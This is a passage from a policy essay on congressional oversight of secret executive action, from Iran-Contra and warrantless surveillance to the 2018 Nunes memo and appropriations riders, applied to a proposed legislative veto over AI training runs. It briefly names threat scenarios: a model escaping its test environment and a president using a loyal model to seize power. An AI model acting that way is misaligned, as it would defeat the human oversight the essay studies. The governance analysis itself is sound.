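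President Reagan did not give even this narrower notice of his arms sales to Iran. In August 1985 he approved an Israeli sale of American anti-tank missiles to Iran, and an American hostage went free as a result. The CIA helped ship a second load in November without a finding. On 5 December Reagan signed a finding that approved the shipment retroactively, and he ordered the CIA not to tell the committees. He feared that they would object and that a leak would endanger the release of more hostages. A second finding on 17 January 1986 repeated the order.

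Congress learned of the sales when a Lebanese publication revealed them that November. In the meantime, the CIA's director, William Casey, had signed an agreement with the leaders of the Senate committee. He promised them advance notice if an ongoing operation was going to supply significant military equipment for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The White House had also been sending profits from the sales to Nicaraguan rebels, despite a ban on funding them.

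Congress wrote most of the present rules in 1991, including the ban on retroactive findings. Some members had wanted notice within 48 hours even in emergencies, but presidents resisted. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they understood "timely" notice to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to meet that timeline but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer, and the law did not settle the dispute.

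Legislators who are told of a one-night raid a few days later can no longer stop it. A training run takes weeks, so legislators who learned of it late could still object to the rest of it.

In 2009, the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the committees, rather than the president, decide who hears about a sensitive operation. President Obama's advisers said they would recommend a veto. Congress settled in 2010 for the written reasons and the 180-day review.

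### Rockefeller's letter

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency monitor the international calls and emails of people in the United States without a warrant. His administration briefed only a few congressional leaders. Senator Jay Rockefeller, who became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2003, attended his first briefing on the program on 17 July that year.

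Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. In passages that Media Matters (2006) published, he wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". According to Talking Points Memo, he could not discuss the programme even with other senators on his committee. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes a passage by the journalist James Risen, who found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

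When the *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, Bush and his advisers suggested that Congress had vetted it in these briefings. Some Democrats replied that they had never approved it, Shrader reports in *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*. Rockefeller released a copy of his letter.

Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, told The Washington Times (2005) that he could not recall Rockefeller objecting at the many briefings they attended together, and that he had often heard him support the programme, most recently two weeks earlier. The letter shows that Rockefeller had doubts after his first briefing, but he may have supported the programme later, as Roberts claimed. Current law requires the president to record which members received notice of a covert action and when, but not what they said.

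The administration may not have been entitled to limit these briefings. Dennis Blair, President Obama's choice for director of national intelligence, told senators in 2009 that the surveillance had not been a covert action, so the Gang of Eight exception should not have applied, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If so, the full committees had a right to know about the surveillance.

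Executive branch lawyers had more effect on the programme than the legislators did. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials concluded that part of it was unlawful and prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to changes. The White House had called in the Gang of Eight during the dispute. Alberto Gonzales, then the president's counsel, later testified that the leaders had agreed the surveillance should continue. Several Democrats who were there denied this. The Justice Department lawyers could study the legal opinions, argue with one another and threaten resignations that Bush feared. Legislators who hear about a training run in one oral briefing, without staff, would be in Rockefeller's position, and the developer could later claim that they had raised no objection.

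### When objections changed an operation

The best-documented success came from a full committee. In 1988 the Reagan administration wanted to remove Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, who faced drug charges in Florida. The Senate Intelligence Committee supported two findings that offered his opponents limited help. A third authorised the CIA to work with disaffected Panamanian officers to remove him, by force if necessary. That finding ruled out helping anyone assassinate him but acknowledged that he might die. The committee voted 13 to 1 to ask Reagan to withdraw it. According to Snider, the administration thought the committee was overreacting, but it promised to warn Noriega if it learned that its partners planned to kill him.

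The next year President George H. W. Bush told the committee that he no longer considered the promise binding, and the committee backed down. In October 1989 Panamanian officers tried and failed to overthrow Noriega. Members of Congress criticised the White House for not supporting them, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, blamed the committee's objections and its funding cuts. David Boren, the committee's chairman, said on the same television programme that the committee had given the administration all the money and authority it had asked for. A committee that stopped an American training run could expect similar blame if a Chinese developer then finished a comparable model.

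Objections by individual members have a weaker record. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican member of the Gang of Eight, said in 2009 that he had complained to President George W. Bush at least once and got a policy changed, but his claim is hard to check. In 2003 Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to the CIA urging it not to destroy its interrogation videotapes. The agency destroyed them in 2005.

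Snider argues that most administrations give way if a committee still opposes an operation after a full discussion. They want Congress on their side in case the operation fails or becomes public, and they may need it to provide money later. He concedes that this has not happened often. The public record probably understates how often, since an operation that a president quietly drops usually stays secret. But Snider is describing committees of 15 or 20 people who have staff, hold votes and return to the subject. When only the eight are notified, they have far fewer resources. Most notices about operations against Osama bin Laden before the 2001 attacks seem to have gone only to the eight. Snider found nothing in the official account of those operations to suggest that either committee questioned the plans.

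### Iran and Venezuela in 2025 and 2026

Three recent attacks show how freely a president can choose whom to tell. All three were open military operations, so the covert action rules did not apply. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress before hostilities "in every possible instance" and to report within 48 hours of their start. By custom, presidents often brief the Gang of Eight before such operations.

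On 21 June 2025, American bombers struck three nuclear sites in Iran. Republican leaders heard about the plan in advance, but the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees did not. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, got a short call with few details. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the administration had notified Congress after the planes were safely out of Iran, and that this complied with the law.

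On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The administration did not tell the Gang of Eight beforehand. Trump said Congress tended to leak, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said advance notice would have endangered the mission. The eight received a briefing on 5 January, according to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?*.

The administration gave more notice before it went to war with Iran on 28 February. Rubio briefed the eight for an hour on the Tuesday of that week. WTOP News' *Virginia U.S. Sen. Kaine* (2026) reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's statement that they heard in detail that military action might become necessary to protect American troops and citizens. Rubio telephoned the eight again before the strikes and reached seven. The Armed Services committees heard only after the strikes had begun, according to KIOS's *Iran strikes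 were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026).

Those calls show that an official can reach nearly all of the eight at very short notice, but they gave the eight no power over the decision. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, got a call the night before and complained afterwards that Trump had gone ahead without seeking authorisation from Congress.

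The administration gave most of its reasons for striking Iran after the fact, and they shifted. Two days into the war, Rubio said that Israel had been about to attack Iran and that the United States expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, according to The Spokesman-Review's *GOP defends Iran strikes as Democrats push for war powers vote*. The next day, Trump said that Iran was going to attack first. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said that he had seen "zero evidence" of an imminent threat in two briefings. Schumer would say only that he left a classified briefing with more questions than he had brought, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Who Have Been Briefed On Iran Say They've Still Not Seen* (2026). A legislator who finds secret evidence weak can say so but can't tell voters why.

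In June both chambers voted to end the conflict with Iran, the first time both had done so (Murray, 2026, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*). Trump still resumed military action in July. He formally notified Congress the week after it restarted (CBS News, 2026, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*).

If notice of a training run were only a custom, a developer could tell friendly members early and critics late. To prevent this, a law would need to name the people entitled to notice, set a deadline before the run begins, and require that everyone receive the same document.

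### Who leaks

Presidents usually defend narrow notice by saying that Congress leaks, and sometimes it does. In November 1975 the CIA's director told a closed Senate hearing that the United States was arming groups in Angola, and his testimony reached the *New York Times* the next day. A few months later someone gave the journalist Daniel Schorr a secret House report on intelligence. In 1995 Speaker Newt Gingrich got $18 million for a covert programme against Iran's government added to a secret part of a bill. The press reported the programme before President Clinton signed the bill, and Iran's parliament set up a $20 million fund to counter it.

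The best-known recent case, like the atomic committee's lost papers, involved staff rather than a member. James Wolfe, who ran security at the Senate Intelligence Committee for nearly three decades, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters and received a two-month sentence. Prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information.

People who work for the executive branch leak too, and have caused much larger losses. Edward Snowden, a government contractor, took a vast number of surveillance documents in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted secret papers about the war in Ukraine online. A Justice Department lawyer, Thomas Tamm, later said he had tipped off the *New York Times* about Bush's warrantless surveillance, which the administration had hidden from most of Congress. Oliver North, the White House aide behind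 the Iran arms sales, complained to Congress in 1987 about leaks about an earlier operation against hijackers. *Newsweek* then identified North as one of its sources for that story.

Presidents condemn leaks, but by 2013 the government had ever prosecuted only about a dozen suspected leakers. That year, the law professor David Pozen argued in *The Leaky Leviathan* that senior officials tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. They use anonymous disclosures to test ideas, fight rivals and shape the news, and reporters would trust those disclosures less if everyone knew that only authorised ones went unpunished. He cited a survey from the 1980s in which 42% of current and former senior officials said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press.

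This evidence weakens the claim that Congress is unusually likely to leak, but it doesn't prove that legislators keep secrets better than officials do. Most leakers are never caught, so nobody has a reliable count. The executive branch also has far more people with access to secrets, and presidents often tell Congress too little for it to have much to leak.

### Why courts can't punish every disclosure

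The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from being "questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in either chamber. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected Gravel and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for their arrangements with a private publisher.

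A senator could therefore read a developer's secrets aloud in the Senate, and neither a prosecutor nor the company could take the senator to court for it. The senator would not have that protection for giving the same papers to a reporter. The chamber can punish a member for either disclosure, and can expel one by a two-thirds vote. Members can also lose their access. Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see a draft of its report on the Iran arms sales, although the draft was unclassified.

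The clause lets legislators threaten to expose a secret plan on the floor, a power the notice rules do not give them. In 1970 Senator William Fulbright somehow heard about the plans for Chile. According to Richard Helms, then the CIA director, Fulbright warned him that if he caught the agency interfering in the election, he would "get up on the Senate floor and blow the operation". The CIA went ahead anyway. A member who knew of a reckless training run could make the same threat, and it might work better on a company that worries about customers and investors. The risk of exposure also gives developers a reason to tell members as little as the law allows.

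### What a committee would need to see

Snider thinks that members of Congress can judge a covert action without mastering technical data, because the decision usually depends on politics. This is partly true of a training run. Whether the benefits of a more capable model justify a given risk is a political question. But members also have to know how large the risk is, and without expert staff they would struggle to assess it, as Rockefeller struggled to assess what he was told.

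A committee would need several kinds of information, and a leak would do much more harm with some than with others.

| Information | What it is for | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The plan: compute, dates, site and purpose | Spotting an unusually large run in time to object | Moderate: rivals learn the schedule and investors can trade on it |
| Test results from earlier models and early copies of the new one | Estimating what the new model will be able to do | Low for summary scores; severe for unpatched security flaws or steps towards a biological weapon |
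| Security and containment measures | Judging whether a thief could steal the model or the model could escape its test environment | High until the developer fixes any weaknesses |
| Training methods and data | Estimating how capable a model the compute will produce | High for the company, and for the American lead if China obtains them |
| Model weights | Nothing that members could read for themselves | Severe and permanent, because anyone with enough chips could run the model |

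Independent testers could examine saved copies of the model on the developer's own computers and report to the committee, so the weights would never have to leave the developer. The committee's experts might need to read some of the training methods on site, but its members would not.

The remaining material doesn't all need the same secrecy. A leaked plan for a covert raid may get people killed, while a leaked plan for a training run loses the company some of its advantage. A site with 100,000 chips is also hard to hide. The commercial risk is a poor reason to keep the plan and the summary scores from a full committee and its staff. The details of a working cyberattack or a dangerous biological experiment need more protection, and a few members and cleared experts could review them in a secure room. Classification rules would not automatically cover a private company's information, so Congress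 would also have to decide what the committee's staff could keep and what would happen to anyone who passed it on.

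## Party control of the House Intelligence Committee

The House Intelligence Committee is the closest existing model for a group of legislators who would review secret evidence about training runs. Its members have expert staff and regular briefings from the spy agencies, but they have split by party over how to use what they learn, most famously in 2018. The Senate's committee did similar work in the same years with much less partisanship, so rules and personalities seem to matter as well as party.

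### The memo of 2018

In October 2016 a secret court that handles foreign intelligence cases gave the FBI permission to monitor Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The court renewed the order three times. By early 2018 Trump was president, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and a special counsel was investigating links between Trump's campaign and Russia.

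On 18 January 2018 the committee's Republican staff completed a short classified memo for committee chair Devin Nunes and his Republican colleagues. It alleged that the FBI had relied on a dossier by Christopher Steele, a former British spy, without telling the court that the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign had paid for his work.

Hardly anyone who would vote on the memo had seen the evidence behind it. The Justice Department had given the committee more than 1,000 pages of documents on condition that only one member from each party and a few staff read them. Trey Gowdy read them for the Republicans, and Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat, read them for his party. The Department of Justice (2018) pointed out in a letter to Nunes on 24 January that he had not read them. The department called it "extraordinarily reckless" to publish the memo before officials could check it for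 harm to national security. Nunes's side had refused to show the memo to the department or the FBI. They had even refused to give a copy to the staff of Richard Burr, the Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to a CNN report quoted in emptywheel's *The increasing panic surrounding the Nunes extraordinarily reckless plan to release memo* (2018).

The committee met on 29 January to decide whether to publish. Jurecic (2018) went through the meeting motion by motion in *It Was Worse than You Think*. Schiff asked for a briefing from the FBI and the Justice Department before the vote. Nunes refused, saying that the committee was investigating both agencies, which Schiff had not known. Schiff then asked the committee to publish the Democrats' reply at the same time, but the Republicans voted that down. When another Democrat, Jim Himes, asked whether the committee would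 remove highly classified details, Nunes said only that it would "make the content available".

The transcript in the House Intelligence Committee's *Business Meeting* (2018) lists 12 Republicans and nine Democrats as present. The Republicans all voted to release the memo, and the Democrats all voted against. Yet when Jurecic and a colleague asked the Republicans' offices whether they had faith in the memo's factual conclusions, only three said yes.

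The majority used a provision of House Rule X that lets the committee disclose classified information when it decides the public interest requires disclosure. The president then has five days to object, according to *House Intel votes to release controversial surveillance memo to the public* (Pappas 2018). If he objects, the full House decides. No one had successfully used the provision before, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

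On 31 January the FBI publicly expressed "grave concerns" that the memo left out important facts. Nunes called the objections spurious. Two days later Trump overruled the FBI and declassified the memo. In its letter to Nunes, the White House (2018) said it was treating the committee's vote as a request for declassification, because only the president could grant it. The episode therefore left open whether a committee can publish a secret that the president wants to keep.

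The Democrats' reply came out 22 days after the majority's memo. The committee voted unanimously on 5 February to release it, after a week in which Republicans had been "getting hammered" for hiding it, as Schiff put it in CBS News' *House Intel votes to release Democratic rebuttal memo*. Trump held it back on security grounds, and a redacted version came out on 24 February. By then he had claimed that the majority's memo "totally vindicates" him.

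Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, tried to have the House censure Nunes's conduct. Her resolution, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Raising a Question of the Privileges of the House* (2018), accused him of changing the memo after the committee voted on it and before he sent it to the president. The House blocked it by 236 votes to 190.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to monitor Page. He also found that the FBI had an adequate reason to open its wider investigation, and he found no evidence that political bias had influenced that decision. So Nunes was right that something had gone badly wrong with the surveillance, and the Democrats were mistaken on an important point when they denied any abuse, but it took an independent office nearly two years to establish this.

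A committee that reviewed AI models could mislead people in the same way by publishing a few alarming test results and withholding the reassuring ones, or the reverse. The developer might be unable to answer without revealing its own secrets. A rule requiring both parties to release their accounts on the same day would have prevented some of the unfairness in 2018 without delaying the majority's memo by much.

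### Removing members and replacing the chair

The Speaker appoints the committee's members, whereas the full House elects the members of most committees. By custom, the Speaker accepts the minority leader's choices for the minority's seats. In January 2023, Speaker Kevin McCarthy refused to reappoint Schiff and another Democrat, Eric Swalwell. He accused Schiff of misleading the public about Trump and Russia, and cited Swalwell's past contact with a suspected Chinese agent. The FBI had not accused Swalwell of wrongdoing over that contact.

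Democrats called McCarthy's removal of Schiff and Swalwell revenge for 2021, when the Democratic-controlled House voted to remove two Republicans, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar, from their committees over violent social media posts. McCarthy could remove Schiff and Swalwell on his own, but he needed a vote of the full House to remove Ilhan Omar, a Democrat, from the Foreign Affairs Committee. He won that vote 218 to 211.

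The Speaker can replace even a chair from his own party. In January 2025, days before Trump's second inauguration, Speaker Mike Johnson replaced Mike Turner, the Republican chair, with Rick Crawford. Turner had strongly supported aid to Ukraine, which many of Trump's allies opposed. He told CBS News that Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Trump's home in Florida. Johnson denied that Trump had made the decision and said the committee needed a fresh start.

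A chair can lose the post abruptly without any finding of misconduct. If a chair objected to a training run that the president wanted, the Speaker could replace the chair before the run finished.

Under Crawford, the committee voted behind closed doors in March 2026 to give federal prosecutors classified records about John Brennan, a former CIA director and prominent critic of Trump. The prosecutors were investigating whether Brennan had lied to Congress about an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Brennan denies lying. *Federal prosecutors to get classified House documents in Brennan probe* (Rabinowitz, 2026) reported that career prosecutors had told their superiors the case was not strong. Congress has a real interest in punishing witnesses who lie to it, but the vote also shows that records a committee collects for oversight can end up in a criminal case the president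 favours, which an AI executive who had fallen out with the White House would have reason to worry about.

The minority's complaints in late 2026 concerned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Two other House committees were to interview him on 1 December, and the Intelligence Committee expected to take part until Crawford withdrew it the day before.

Himes, by now the senior Democrat, said this would delay getting to the truth, because members who received regular intelligence briefings were best placed to ask how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Crawford wanted to question Huang in a classified session instead, but had not scheduled one by 2 December, according to AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*. Himes then met Huang alone for 45 minutes at Huang's request. Crawford's spokesperson called the meeting "inappropriate" and disrespectful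 to the other members, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee*.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, accused Republicans of trying to bury the scandal. Republicans had a motive, because Trump had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, but the evidence that they acted on it is mixed. Crawford's worry about exposing secrets in an unclassified interview was reasonable. Drozdiak and Birnbaum's *Nvidia CEO Huang to avoid intelligence panel scrutiny in Congress hearing* also reports Republicans on both sides: Ann Wagner called the committee's absence "disgraceful", while Greg Steube defended the plan for a classified hearing. The two committees that did question Huang had Republican chairs, one of whom, Brian Mast, accused him of "willful blindness".

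### Why the Senate committee did better

The Senate created its Intelligence Committee in 1976 with rules meant to keep either party from dominating it. The majority ordinarily has one more seat than the minority, regardless of how many Senate seats it holds. The senior minority member is vice-chair and runs meetings when the chair is away; on most committees, another majority member would do this. In 2018 the House Intelligence Committee had 13 Republicans and nine Democrats, so the majority could lose a vote only if several of its members defected.

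The House and Senate intelligence committees both investigated Russia's interference in the 2016 election, and Republicans controlled both when the investigations began. Republicans on the House committee ended its inquiry in spring 2018 with a report that found no collusion by Trump's campaign and disputed the intelligence agencies' view that Putin had wanted Trump to win. The committee's Democrats refused to endorse it. That September, members still split along party lines, 13 to 8, on a motion to close a meeting for security reasons, according to a House Intelligence Committee record.

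Burr and his Democratic vice-chair, Mark Warner, led the Senate inquiry together until May 2020, when Burr stepped aside as chair during an investigation into his stock trades. Marco Rubio became acting chair, and the committee published the last of its five volumes that August. The fourth had endorsed the agencies' work on Russia's aims. The fifth ran to nearly 1,000 pages and described contacts between Trump's campaign chairman and a man it identified as a Russian intelligence officer as a grave threat. The committee approved it by 14 to 1, but senators from the two parties disagreed, in separate statements, about whether its findings amounted to collusion.

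The one-seat margin probably helped, because the chair could lose a vote if a single Republican defected, but it can't be the whole explanation. Senators serve six-year terms and depend less on their party leaders than House members do, and Burr and Warner both wanted a joint report. The same rules did not prevent a split over the CIA's brutal interrogation of prisoners after 2001. Republican staff withdrew from that inquiry in 2009, and only one Republican voted for the report when the committee approved it 9 to 6 in December 2012.

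Agreement also took time. The Russia inquiry lasted three and a half years, longer than a committee would have to decide on dozens of training runs combined.

### Legislators and their own president

The constitutional theory behind checks and balances assumes that legislators will defend Congress against the president because they want power for themselves. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that political parties undermined this assumption almost from the start. A legislator's career depends on the success of their party, which depends heavily on how voters see its president. Members of the president's party therefore gain little by embarrassing him, while members of the other party gain a lot.

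Levinson and Pildes argue that Congress and the president check each other more or less as the framers intended when different parties control them, but that the check is much weaker when one party controls both, even though the law is the same. They suggested giving the opposition some powers of its own during periods of one-party control, including over investigations, so that some check remains.

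Early evidence suggested that divided government made little difference to how often Congress investigated the executive. David Mayhew, a political scientist, reached this finding in *Divided We Govern* (1991) by counting major investigations between 1946 and 1990. He found 31, each of which had produced front-page stories in the *New York Times* on at least 20 days.

But the parties were much less unified for most of that period than they are now. In *Investigating the President* (2016), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler studied hearings from 1898 to 2014 and found that the House investigated the executive much more when the opposition controlled the chamber, especially when the parties were far apart. The pattern was weaker in the Senate. They also estimated that 20 more days of investigative hearings in a month lowered a president's public approval by about 2.5 percentage points, so the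 president's allies in Congress have a good reason not to hold them.

The *Boston Globe* reported in 2005 that a Republican-run House committee had taken 140 hours of sworn testimony in the 1990s on whether President Clinton had used the White House Christmas card list to find donors. Under President George W. Bush, the Republican House took 12 hours of testimony on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The *Globe* also found that the House's main investigative committee held 135 oversight hearings in 1993 and 1994, but 37 in 2003 and 2004. One party controlled both Congress and the White House in 1993–94 and again in 2003–04, so legislators can choose to scrutinise a president of their own party.

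Recent events fit the theory fairly well. Congress gave the spy agencies little scrutiny in the first two years of Trump's second term, while the administration forced out hundreds of officers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies*. Himes promised to investigate after he becomes chair in January 2027. Hindustan Times' *White House warns Democrats against probes into Trump administration* reports that the White House has warned that the Democrats' planned investigations may amount to "blatant criminality".

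Legislators do sometimes resist a president of their own party. Republican-led chambers voted in June 2026 to end the conflict with Iran, and Mast's committee approved the chip export bill by 42 to 2 over the objections of Trump's AI adviser. But those who want a veto over AI training can't count on such resistance, especially within a few weeks.

### Party control and a training veto

Leaving aside the *Chadha* ruling, suppose a committee like this one could stop a training run by majority vote. How well the veto worked would depend on who controlled the committee and where the danger came from. The executive might order a run for its own use, to train a model loyal to the president, for example, or a company might start a reckless run for profit.

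| | Danger from the executive | Danger from a company |
|---|---|---|
| **President's party controls the committee** | The veto probably fails, because the majority has little reason to oppose the president | The veto works if the president dislikes the company and probably fails if he favours it. The committee could help him punish a company he dislikes |
| **Opposition controls the committee** | The veto works best here, though the majority might also block a safe run to deny the president a success | The veto can work even if the president favours the company. The committee could punish a company for being close to him |

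The veto is least reliable when the president's party controls the committee and the president wants the training run to go ahead. One such case is a run by a company working with him, which is among the most worrying routes to a seizure of power.

The president's party has controlled the House for 16 of the 46 years from January 1981 to January 2027, or about a third of the time. But every president from Clinton on began his first term with his party in control of the House, and Trump began his second term the same way. The veto would therefore tend to be weakest when a president had just taken office and had the most power.

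When the danger comes from a company, the risk of abuse is greatest if the president and the committee both dislike that company. The president can act against it without the committee, as the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. But a committee vote would make a grudge look like a considered judgement, and the evidence could stay secret.

An opposition majority has different temptations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats promised after the November election to investigate Nvidia and its dealings with the administration. They have strong grounds to do so. But if they also held a veto over training, a company that the president had helped might reasonably wonder whether they would judge its next model on safety alone.

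### Rules against capture and what they cost

Giving the parties equal numbers of seats would stop either from acting alone. The House Ethics Committee, which investigates members' conduct, has five members from each party. In November 2024 it split along party lines over whether to publish its report on Matt Gaetz, a Republican former member accused of paying for sex, so the report stayed secret. A month later at least one Republican joined the Democrats and the committee released it. If a training run could go ahead during a tie, a month would be long enough for the developer to complete much of it.

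The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six members when full. No more than three can belong to one party, and the commission needs four votes to act. When it splits three to three on a complaint, the accused campaign escapes a penalty. This design weakens enforcement, as its critics say, but it also gives parties the protection against politically motivated cases that its defenders value.

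A supermajority rule is a milder version. Under a three-fifths rule, the 22-member House committee of 2018 would have needed 14 votes to release the memo, so its 13 Republicans would have needed one Democrat. Under a two-thirds rule, they would have needed two. On a 15-member committee with a majority of one, a two-thirds rule requires ten votes, including at least two from the minority.

A committee could instead leave the decision to its chair and senior minority member jointly. Two people can act quickly, and both parties would be represented. But the law must specify whether both have to agree to start a training run or to stop one, because either member alone could block a run under the first rule and keep it going under the second.

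If both parties must approve a training run, either can stop it alone. The opposition can then block a president's dangerous project even when his party controls Congress, but it can also block a harmless run by a company it dislikes. If both parties must object to stop a run, neither can block a company out of dislike alone, but the president's party can protect any project he wants. Giving the parties equal seats or requiring a supermajority leads to the same choice, because a deadlocked committee stops the run under an approval rule and lets it continue under a blocking rule.

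No single voting rule protects against both a dangerous president and a vindictive committee. Congress could use different rules for different training runs, so that either party's leader could stop a run for the government but both would have to agree to stop a private one. But the largest AI companies sell to the government and to everyone else, so a president could have a loyal model built as an ordinary commercial product. A compromise might be to let either leader pause any run for a week or two and require both to extend the pause. This would give the opposition time to raise the alarm, and would limit a company's losses if a leader paused its run out of spite.

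Fixed terms would limit the Speaker's power over who sits on the committee. If members served for, say, six years and only a two-thirds vote of the House could remove them, McCarthy could not have dropped Schiff and Swalwell by himself, and Johnson could not have removed Turner. But it would also be harder to remove a member who became careless with secrets, or who took bribes as Senator Menendez did. Members should also leave when their terms end, so that they don't grow as close to the industry as some on the atomic committee did.

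A House majority that wanted to capture the committee could first repeal all these protections, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules and the House adopts a new set by simple majority every two years. Putting the protections in a statute would make repeal more embarrassing, but such statutes usually include a clause recognizing each chamber's right to change its own procedures at any time. The Senate committee's near-equal membership has lasted since 1976 mainly because each party expects to be in the minority again.

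## Stopping a programme by refusing it money

Congress's control of federal spending is the closest thing it has to a lawful veto over a dangerous programme. A federal agency can't pay for a training run unless both chambers have provided the money, so either chamber can stop the run by refusing. This gives Congress much more power over models that the government trains for itself than over the most capable models, which companies train with their own money.

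### Appropriations, riders and reprogramming

The Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out money unless a law provides for it. Such a law is called an appropriation, and Congress passes a dozen large ones in a normal year. Each chamber's Appropriations Committee has 12 subcommittees that write them, most with fewer than 20 members. Three of the 12 cover most federal work on AI: one funds the Pentagon, one the national laboratories, and one the federal centre that tests AI models. An official who knowingly spends money that Congress has not provided commits a crime, although no one appears ever to have been convicted of it.

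Appropriations work like the joint resolution of approval, because nothing happens until Congress acts. When Congress has not passed appropriations by the start of the financial year, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues existing programmes and bars the Pentagon from starting new ones. The government was running on such a law in late 2026, with a deadline of 11 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*.

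Congress can also attach a rider, a clause that restricts how an agency may use its money. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 9495* (2026), the defence spending bill for 2027, funds foreign forces that fight Islamic State. Its riders bar the Pentagon from spending that money on portable anti-aircraft missiles and require it to notify Congress 15 days before committing any of it. A president who dislikes a rider can block it only by vetoing the whole bill, including money he wants, so he often signs. Most riders expire after a year unless Congress renews them.

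Many appropriations are lump sums, and the amount intended for each project appears only in the committee's report. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that such reports do not legally bind an agency. Agencies usually follow them anyway and ask the committees before moving money from one project to another, which is called reprogramming. The House Appropriations Committee (2025) told the Pentagon to keep following guidance for weapons accounts that the committee first issued with the 2008 bill. The committees' power to refuse such requests rests on custom, for the reasons given in the discussion of *Chadha*.

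An agency needs statutory authority to move money between accounts. Defence spending laws give the Pentagon some of this authority, but not for anything that Congress has refused to fund. In 2019 the Pentagon used it to move $2.5 billion towards President Trump's border wall, although House committees had objected. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the transfers were illegal, but by then the government had spent much of the money because the Supreme Court had allowed construction to continue during the case.

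### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened an office to look for terrorists in huge collections of data. Its main project, Total Information Awareness, aimed to search records such as travel bookings, card payments and medical files for suspicious patterns. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan, headed the office. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress about the Iran arms sales, though an appeals court overturned the verdict.

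The project became front-page news in November 2002. A rider by Senator Ron Wyden became law the following February. It cut off the project's money unless the administration sent Congress a detailed report within 90 days or the president certified that stopping would endanger national security. It also barred agencies from using the system on Americans unless Congress passed a law allowing it. The Pentagon delivered the report in May and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. In July, Wyden and another senator revealed that Poindexter's office was planning an online market where traders could bet on events such as assassinations. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, and Poindexter soon resigned.

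The defence spending law for 2004 then banned any federal money for the programme, its components or a successor. But the same section exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, and left the details to a classified annex to the bill. Agencies could use these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. The public report on the bill closed Poindexter's office and let DARPA keep some less controversial projects on disease outbreaks, translation and war games.

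Shane Harris (2006), in *TIA Lives On* in National Journal, traced the two most important parts of the programme to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency. One, now code-named Basketball, was the core system for combining the tools, which a contractor had been building for $19 million. The other, renamed Topsail, was software to help analysts anticipate attacks. Harris later wrote that the research on protecting people's privacy was dropped in the move.

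The annex authorised the work, so the agency had not defied Congress. The ban did end an unclassified programme that outsiders could criticise, and it put legal limits on the rest. But anyone who read only the headlines would have thought Congress had ended all of the work. A ban on a government training run could fail in the same way if the public text forbade a named project while the annex funded its parts. Congress could avoid this by forbidding any federal run above a compute threshold, whatever its name, and allowing no exceptions in the annex.

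A large training run would be harder to hide than a software project. The House's 2027 bill sets aside $28.5 million in one line for "certain classified activities" without describing them. That amount would not pay for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs billions. The appropriations leaders would therefore almost certainly have to know about such a cluster, as four committee chairs knew about the atomic bomb.

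### The Boland amendments

In the early 1980s the CIA was arming the Contra rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government. Edward Boland, the Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, wrote a rider that barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing" that government. The House passed it by 411 to 0 in December 1982. Because the rider banned spending only for that purpose, the administration was easily able to keep arming the Contras by saying that its purpose was to stop arms reaching rebels in El Salvador.

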